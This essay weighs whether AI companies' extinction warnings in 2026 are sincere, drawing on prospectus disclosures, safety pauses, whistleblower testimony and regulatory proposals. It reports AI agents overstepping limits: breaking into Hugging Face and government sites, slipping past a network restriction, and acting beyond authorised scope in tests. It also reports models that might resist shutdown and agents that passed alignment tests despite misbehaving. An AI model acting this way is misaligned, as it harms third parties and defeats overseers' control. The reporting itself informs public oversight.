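Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that a company must issue before it sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put the whole document at 335 pages. The length of the risk section means little, since companies about to go public commonly list every risk their lawyers can think of, and Anthropic's list included hackers, lawsuits and a dispute with the Pentagon. More unusually, Anthropic stated that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic also acknowledged this concern among its own staff. The company wrote that its models might resist being shut down, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

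A prospectus is useful evidence because misleading investors is illegal. Investors can sue over a serious risk that the company left out, so Anthropic had a strong reason to mention extinction whether or not it expected the subject to attract buyers. Addison Yeaman, the cigarette company lawyer, recommended a warning on the packet in 1963 for a similar reason. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence of candour, but its emphasis is more informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, read the filing closely and complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thought Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as it could and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Mowshowitz has long believed that the danger is very great, so he would find most corporate descriptions of it too mild. Still, a company that regarded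 fear as its best sales pitch would hardly have given it so little emphasis in a document for investors.

By his account, the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. I. J. Good described this process in 1965, and Bostrom feared people might not be able to stop it. So Anthropic does promote to investors the capability that makes the technology frightening, though it confines its discussion of the dangers to the section on risks.

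Advertisements for the public are tamer still, and they sell convenience. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial success. In some, AI organises a book club or helps with a eulogy. Google withdrew an advertisement in which its Gemini model helped write a child's letter, because viewers hated it, according to Mother Jones (2026).

### Why a sincere warning can still sell

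Serazio thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", though he does not accuse anyone of lying. This is the most defensible form of the marketing charge, because a listener who believes that a machine could defeat the whole human race will also believe that it can do office work, whatever the speaker's motives. A sincere speaker may even sell the product better, since people give more weight to a warning that seems to go against the speaker's interests. Coxon had resigned and accused both his former employers of recklessness, but in his posts he still told a vast audience that the two companies were close to building the most powerful technology in history.

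It is unclear whether the warnings bring in more money than they drive away. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused any of the increase. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. There is also evidence that the warnings hurt the companies. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Axios' *The AI twilight zone* described the leading laboratories as "in full panic" about public dislike of AI. His posts had drawn 142 million views on X, and members of Congress from both parties were demanding action. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who had opposed strict rules, said the risks called for guardrails.

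Perhaps fear of AI helped OpenAI in early 2023, when it needed attention and capital, and hurt the industry by 2026, when it had both and was worried about voters. This is a guess, but it fits Altman's changing tone. If it is right, a company's warnings deserve more trust in 2026 than in early 2023.

### The case for distraction

In Scientific American in 2023, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the best-known case that the warnings distracted from present harms. They were concerned that chatbots were already producing text that people could mistake for reliable information, that repeated bigotry from the internet, and that sounded authoritative without citing real sources. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* added exploited workers, stolen data and AI's energy use to the list of harms. A June 2023 editorial in Nature called for an end to talk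 of tomorrow's doomsday when AI posed risks today. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, the editors thought "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" were not constructive.

These critics mostly think extinction is very unlikely, but the distraction charge does not depend on that. Hearings that focus on extinction have less time for other dangers. The companies also have a motive to emphasize the distant danger, because only present harms bring lawsuits. One critic quoted by Bristow and colleagues complained that in conversations about a machine destroying the world, "we're not talking about humans being underpaid". Merchant noted in 2023 that several large companies had just dismissed their AI ethics teams.

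Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, rewrote the argument as a set of premises so that they could check each one. In their version, talk of extinction distracts from present harm through four effects: it increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about extinction. They asked whether each effect was happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether the effect would take attention from anything else.

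The philosophers concluded that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". Executives dominated policy discussions in tobacco and energy too, usually by playing risks down, so their prominence does not need a special explanation. Google took Gemini's image generator offline in February 2024 because its historically inaccurate pictures were hurting the company's brand. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed bills against faked images in the same season that he vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. The philosophers accepted that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to stop a future system from escaping control, and money spent on one kind of research is not available for another.

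The analysis does more to expose gaps in the critics' case than to prove the opposite. A handful of examples cannot show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the seven philosophers and social scientists, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter that provoked many of the critics.

### Testing the charge on the public

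*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether such warnings distract from present harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

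Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms rose slightly rather than falling, although in the third experiment the rise could have been chance. People thought present harms more likely than extinction whichever headlines they had read.

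One result in the second experiment favoured the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance, so they applied a stricter standard, which this result narrowly missed. The third experiment was larger and asked each participant about every outcome instead of one of each kind. The rating was 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no change. The published figures imply that the true effect in that experiment was roughly between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely.

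This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people indifferent to bias or false information, but the paper's title claims more than that. Participants answered straight after reading, and by 2024 most had probably seen a year of news about extinction, which may already have had whatever effect it would have. More importantly, a person filling in a rating scale can rate every risk as worrying. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes put the finding more carefully, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

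### Journalists, legislators and funders

The charge that the warnings distracted from present harms is mostly about people who must divide limited attention or money, such as newspaper editors, committee chairs and foundations. The evidence on this is thin. The Swedish opinion pieces that Bruinsma and colleagues studied dealt far more often with short-term risks than with long-term ones, which is the reverse of what the critics would expect. Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Declaration both covered bias as well as catastrophe, but governments may mention a problem in a document and still give it little money or staff.

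Funding is the hardest part to judge. Critics say that advocates of work on existential risk are better organised and have placed sympathetic people in influential jobs. Bristow and colleagues note that others dispute whether work on present harms has lost money as a result. Swoboda and colleagues point out that foundations went on supporting organisations concerned with AI ethics. Neither claim shows what those organisations would have received without the attention to existential risk. Comparing foundations' published grants, or the subjects of parliamentary hearings, before and after May 2023 could help.

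It is also unclear how long warnings of extinction hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want the public to press for regulation, concluded in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that such warnings had not produced lasting engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more response to nearer harms, such as unemployment and damage to mental health. If warnings of extinction are soon forgotten, they cannot distract people from present harms for long. Ten months after the paper, however, Congress reacted within two days to Coxon's posts warning of extinction. Bernie Sanders, one of the senators who responded, had already proposed a moratorium on new data centres and now called his colleagues to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers", so in his case, at least, the newer worry added to the older one.

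## Have the companies acted on their warnings at a cost to themselves?

The leading AI companies have given up some time and revenue for safety, mostly in 2026, but they have committed far more money to building stronger models. This record matters because a chief executive gives up very little by signing a statement. A delay or a withheld model is good evidence of sincerity only if the company loses more than it gains in security, reputation or legal protection, and had a real choice.

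### Two promises

In July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement, OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much cleverer than people. Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the statement, led it with Jan Leike. Both men left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that month that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI received credit for the promise before it had to supply the computing power.

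Anthropic's best-known promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that the company had pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safety measures. Dario Amodei hoped this would push competitors to do the same, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

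Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) defended such revisions before this one happened. He compared the companies' safety commitments to early versions of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves, and he suggested that critics look at how often companies revise them. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. His argument is a good reason to change a badly drawn threshold or a test that does not work, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to stop, the part of the policy most likely to cost Anthropic a lot of money.

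### Spending on speed

Anthropic's spending is easier to trace than its rivals' because the company sold shares in November 2026. thezvi put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and a headline in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) gave $900.9 billion for all its committed infrastructure spending. About $450 billion is for cloud computing over seven to ten years, under contracts that Anthropic mostly cannot cancel. These contracts make a long pause less likely, because Anthropic would still be paying for computers it wasn't using. David Hsu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

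The companies have also kept releasing new models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, pointed out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September 2026 call for the industry to slow down, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that Anthropic's use of its own AI probably explained around 80 percent of the gain.

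But racing does not prove that a company is insincere. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argued that Anthropic's conduct fits a plan to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use its lead to do safety research before going further. CA23 thinks this plan is deeply flawed. But until the time came to stop, a company that followed it sincerely would look much the same as one that cared only about winning.

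### What the companies held back

The table lists the main occasions on which a company delayed or withheld a model for stated reasons of safety.

| Action | Date | Length | Likely price | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds its first Claude chatbot | Summer 2022 | Several months | Perhaps billions of dollars | Its own choice |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos | February to June 2026 | About four months | Part of a lead of several months | Its own choice at first, then also a White House veto |
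| OpenAI pauses some training | August 2026 | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest run | A short delay | A break-in by its agents |
| OpenAI pauses most work on its best models | September 2026 | Open-ended | Unknown | Further incidents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | Until a later version replaced it by late November | Some weeks of sales | Unauthorised behaviour in tests |
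| Anthropic delays training its next model | November 2026 to January 2027 | At least six weeks | Part of its lead | Its own choice, though it also protects the company's secrets |

The earliest case is among the most persuasive. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had about 50 employees and a chatbot that impressed everyone working on it. TIME reported that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune, but held the model back for more safety testing because he feared starting a race. No accident or law required him to wait. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. But few people foresaw how popular a chatbot would be, so Amodei probably expected to lose much less than the billions TIME thought the decision had cost. The decision also won him credibility among people who worry about AI, some of whom Anthropic wanted to hire. TIME disclosed that its co-owner, Marc Benioff, runs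 Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic.

Withholding Mythos from the public was a larger sacrifice, but a company with no concern for humanity might have made it too. According to thezvi's *AI #163*, the model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to cybersecurity companies so that they could repair the flaws, and did not offer it to the public. A company that sold such a tool to anyone would have risked lawsuits and a government ban. *AI #167* reported that by May the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access, so the restriction was no longer wholly voluntary. The public got a comparable model with added safeguards in June, according to *AI #172*.

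Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk" of its lead. The loss is hard to see in the company's sales, which rose from an annual rate of $30 billion in early April to $44 billion a month later. Anthropic also seems to have been short of computing power, because it could raise its customers' usage limits as soon as it leased another data centre in May. If so, it gave up less by withholding a new product, because it was already rationing its existing ones.

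OpenAI's pauses were responses to incidents. Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The investigation revealed that OpenAI had for months trained models with access to what was in effect a shared message board, according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. On 18 August, Axios reported, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pause did not keep its flagship model off the market for long.

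The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it would stop other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Press Trust of India attributed this to an agent that had slipped past a network restriction on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed American government websites. News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that the company's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Customers would not want such an agent either, so shelving it may also have served OpenAI's commercial interests. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released version 6.2 by late November.

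These pauses are evidence that OpenAI took the incidents seriously, but only weak evidence that Sam Altman believed the warning he signed in 2023, because any manufacturer might stop a production line after an accident.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and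 limited its own staff's use of one.

Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was transferring more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. One hundred people is about 2 percent of the roughly 5,300 Anthropic employed at the end of September, but a much larger share of the specialists who build its models.

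The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rough calculation suggests that the direct loss of sales is small. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would have raised revenue by a tenth, an invented figure, six weeks without it would cost about $800 million. That is 1 percent of the $81 billion Anthropic had just raised from investors, although losing customers to a competitor could cost more.

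The delay also looks small beside METR's estimate. If Anthropic is working twice as fast as it was a year ago, it could stop all progress for six weeks and still make as much progress in the next 52 weeks as it would have made in 92 weeks at last year's pace. Smaller research projects are continuing during the pause and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

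An outsider could not easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches noted that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day training began. But the company had disclosed in its October prospectus, where a false statement would be illegal, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, so the delay is probably real. Anthropic described the delay to investors as protection against the theft of its model, which is also its most valuable property, but in November Amodei added that the time would improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend.

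Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, but this does not show that investors liked the delay, which they could have read about a month earlier. The shares were also recovering from a fall the previous week, and index funds had to buy them that day because a major index was adding the company.

### The companies' defence and Bengio's answer

Amodei has not stopped altogether because he thinks others would carry on. In the November essay he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first, AI will bring great benefits and people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks a careful company at the front of the field can improve the others. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes his example of recruits who tell the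 companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, after which those companies usually become much more interested in it.

The events of 2022 support part of this defence, since Anthropic delayed releasing Claude and the race began anyway. Amodei made a similar case at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. He promised Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each system safe, but said the problem was "bigger than any one company" and needed common global standards.

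Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, answered him at the same meeting. According to Yeni Safak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped. The race, he said, "is not a law of nature; it is the product of choices", and the companies had made those choices themselves. He wanted governments to set binding international rules instead of relying on the companies to regulate themselves.

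Bengio is right about how the race began. OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT, and Anthropic's founders chose to leave OpenAI and start a competitor. Both companies could have raised less money and built more slowly. Even so, one company may be unable to end the race alone. If each company would slow down if the others did, inspectors who could confirm it might be enough. If some would use the chance to overtake, only a rule with penalties would work. Amodei seems to expect that some would, since he wrote that compliance would be universal only if the law required it. He and Bengio therefore agree on the remedy more than their exchange suggests, but by Bengio's argument the companies are also responsible for what they do while there is no such law.

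Under this defence, the companies could also have been more cautious than they have been. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, the leading American companies could slow down together for several months and stay ahead. A single company can also slow down by as much as its lead over the next one. CA23 expected Anthropic's lead to be under a month when the time came to use it. If its lead is that short now, a delay of six weeks is longer than the defence requires, which counts in Anthropic's favour.

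Shareholder pressure is a poor excuse in Anthropic's case. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and the company must by law weigh the public benefit against profit. Its leaders can therefore accept losses that another company's investors might refuse.

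The promise to stop if AI proved too dangerous is harder to assess, because Amodei did not explain what would change his mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, complained that he could find no explanation of how Anthropic would recognise when AI had become too dangerous. Its old Responsible Scaling Policy had been an attempt to define that point in advance. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic already believed their most powerful internal models could not be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

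### Which actions tell sincerity from strategy?

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought contradicted its warnings, including its computing deals and the abandoned pledge. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices that included the delay of Mythos, strict filters on questions about biology, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, a clash with the Pentagon and a gift of 5 percent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Zvi Mowshowitz, who set out both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that these were substantial sacrifices, but thought that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic little choice.

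Most of the actions on either list could have come from a sincere company or a calculating one. Anthropic's support for keeping advanced chips out of China may be sincere, but it also hampers competitors. Companies also commonly delay models for ordinary reasons. In 2024 Anthropic postponed a model called Opus 3.5 without giving a safety reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, so an outsider cannot assume that a company delayed a model out of caution.

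The more useful evidence comes from choices a company made before any accident and that brought it little other benefit. Withholding Claude in 2022 was one such choice, and the first months of the Mythos restriction were probably another. The November delay is weaker evidence, because a company that did not believe its own warnings would still want better security and good publicity. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a company would announce a delay like this 30 percent of the time, and one that believed its warnings would do so 60 percent of the time. Someone who was 50 percent confident that the company was sincere should then become only 67 percent confident.

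A 14-day rule that Amodei announced at the same time is weaker still. For two weeks after training a model that advances its capabilities, Anthropic will not use that model to develop stronger ones, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. Tech Trenches objected that he had not said who would check that Anthropic follows even the 14-day rule. METR's staff might, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in its report on the company's speed.

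A company could pass all of these tests and still be wrong about the danger, because giving something up doesn't make a forecast more accurate. In 1974 Paul Berg and his colleagues put off experiments they wanted to do, and the hazards of recombinant DNA turned out to be much smaller than they had feared. In 2019, when Amodei led its research, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Both decisions were reasonable given what people knew.

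The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about the forecast than any of the delays, because they do not depend on what a chief executive believes. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests, according to the companies' own disclosures. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Several of the companies blamed badly configured tests, and guessing a password does not show that a model could cause human extinction. But the incidents show that models sometimes go well beyond what their developers intended, which was one of the assumptions behind the warnings.

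## Why have the later warnings brought attention but little binding law?

By late 2026, employees, former employees and chief executives of the leading AI companies had all warned that the technology could escape human control, but Congress had passed no law to prevent it. The warnings did get attention. More than 100 million people or bots viewed one researcher's resignation posts, three chief executives addressed the UN Security Council, and members of Congress proposed at least five bills.

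Drawing attention to a warning takes less agreement than passing a law. One senator can call a briefing, and one government can put a subject before the Security Council. A US federal law needs both chambers of Congress to pass the same text and the president to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Most of the binding rules on frontier AI therefore come from the European Union and a few American states.

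### The employees' letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories wrote that AI companies had little obligation to share what they knew about the risks. They considered ordinary whistleblower laws inadequate because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after those routes had failed.

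The signatories had reason to ask, because until May 2024 OpenAI expected departing staff to promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had refused. The New York Times reported that this put about $1.7 million at risk, most of what he owned. OpenAI withdrew the threat after journalists reported it.

The next letter had many more signatories and was much safer to sign. On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, but did not want anybody to do so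 yet.

The letter's signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so their staff gave up nothing by signing. The letter is good evidence that the worry was common inside the companies, although nobody has published how many employees saw it and declined to sign.

### Why did people listen to Jacob Coxon?

Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, had no prominent title and had worked on pretraining for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. One explanation for his influence is that he gave up his Anthropic shares. Employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four, as Mills (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. He could therefore say that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against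 AI Threat* argued that such a warning is harder to dismiss, because most researchers who had left AI companies over safety had waited until their shares were secure.

This was a real sacrifice, but nobody has published what the shares were worth, and he still held shares in OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had risked shares he had already earned, and far fewer people noticed. If giving up money were enough to make a warning effective, his should have had at least as much effect.

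Coxon did not reveal any misconduct either. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared it would do so as the pressure grew. He also described what colleagues at his two employers believed. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, translates his posts as saying that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but were racing because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

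The timing probably mattered more. In 2024 Kokotajlo was warning about something that might happen. By September 2026 OpenAI's agents had attacked another company without being told to, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. Coxon thought that "warning shots" like the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree to slow down. In John Kingdon's model of agenda-setting, the attack was a focusing event, and it confirmed a worry that much of the public already had. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from earlier in the year in which 65 percent of Americans, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Congressional elections were also eight weeks away.

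The incidents and the polls explain why people were ready to hear a warning, but his lost shares also help to explain why they did not dismiss this one as marketing. Because there is only one such case, nobody can say how people would have received the same posts in a quieter year.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk broadly agreed. Amodei had already signed the July letter, so the resignation may only have hastened an essay he would have written anyway.

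On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which had called all 51 members to a hearing for the first time since 2022. He said that, on the current path, humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Two others testified under subpoena (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). One of them, Kokotajlo, said that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had earned "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests and that OpenAI had taken days to notice the attack. If he is right, a company could follow its own testing rules and still miss the problem.

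The other, Alex Turner, had left Google DeepMind in June over a contract with the Pentagon. He had sent Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, who had not finished evaluating them when Google signed the contract. Turner's account is one side of a dispute, but it is more specific than most insiders' warnings because it describes what happened when he tried to change the company from within.

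The companies also sent staff. Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, asked them to estimate the probability of the worst risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent, since none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best", KSAT reported. Dwyer's reasoning was sound, but it would not have reassured anyone who wondered why OpenAI was still training models.

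### What the company heads asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents would do. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, he thought, researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two.

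His plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside every leading company, limits that democratic countries and their companies would agree on, and coordination with China. It was an outline, and left Congress with little to vote on. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, was closer to a bill. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) describes its five principles:

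- **Risk assessments.** Companies would have to assess a new frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as when they release it. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Tests and audits.** A government agency, or an outside body that the government had approved, would test the models. Officials could block a release, or stop training and internal use, if the risk to society was unacceptable.
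- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent inspectors would have nearly the same access as employees.
- **A waiting period.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- **Standards that rise with capability.** Officials could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

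Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. He opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm, answering critics who had complained in September that he kept quiet about liability.

It is unclear whether the rules would work. Zvi Mowshowitz of the blog thezvi, who supports most of them, doubted that audits would have "teeth", because a company could write one risk report to satisfy the law and keep another for its own use. He pointed out that Anthropic already had a framework for California's law and a separate policy of its own.

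OpenAI published a different proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how capable a superintelligent system may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each successive threshold. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

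Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If a model gives every word in a passage a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a better model scores lower. The measure is precise and takes little compute, but companies could compare scores only if they tested their models on the same text and none of them had trained on it. Later training can also make a model better at long tasks, including hacking, without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would also use other tests, which partly addresses this problem.

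VandeHei and Allen reported that Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. The heads of three leading companies had all asked for limits on the same day, but Amodei wanted an act of Congress, Altman described shared standards, and Hassabis backed an international agreement.

### London and Washington answer differently

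Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, addressed the Security Council on 23 September at a meeting convened by France. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that the companies were admitting they could not prevent disaster alone, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

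In 2023 António Guterres had said that governments must take the developers' warnings seriously. Miliband went further and said that the warnings were correct. He promised that Britain would put the control of AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. But the Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, and Britain still had no such law, so believing the warnings was evidently not enough to produce one.

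The United States took nearly the opposite position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global bodies. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

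On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes the post, in which he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Many listeners believed the warnings because it was so unusual for industry leaders to ask for such regulation, but Trump seems to have doubted them for the same reason.

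He did, however, sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The United States and China also agreed on a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents. Both steps respond to the warnings without restricting any company.

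### Five bills and no majority

Members of Congress had several proposals to choose from by mid-September.

| Proposal | Date | Leading sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 4 June 2026 | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Put duties on frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or more, and stop states regulating the development of models for three years |
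| Frontier Act | July | Obernolte, Trahan | Require audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make developers keep a way of shutting down advanced systems |
| Ban on superintelligence | Announced 3 September | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Permanently forbid companies to build or deploy it |
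| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced 9 September | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Have a federal standards agency write guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents |

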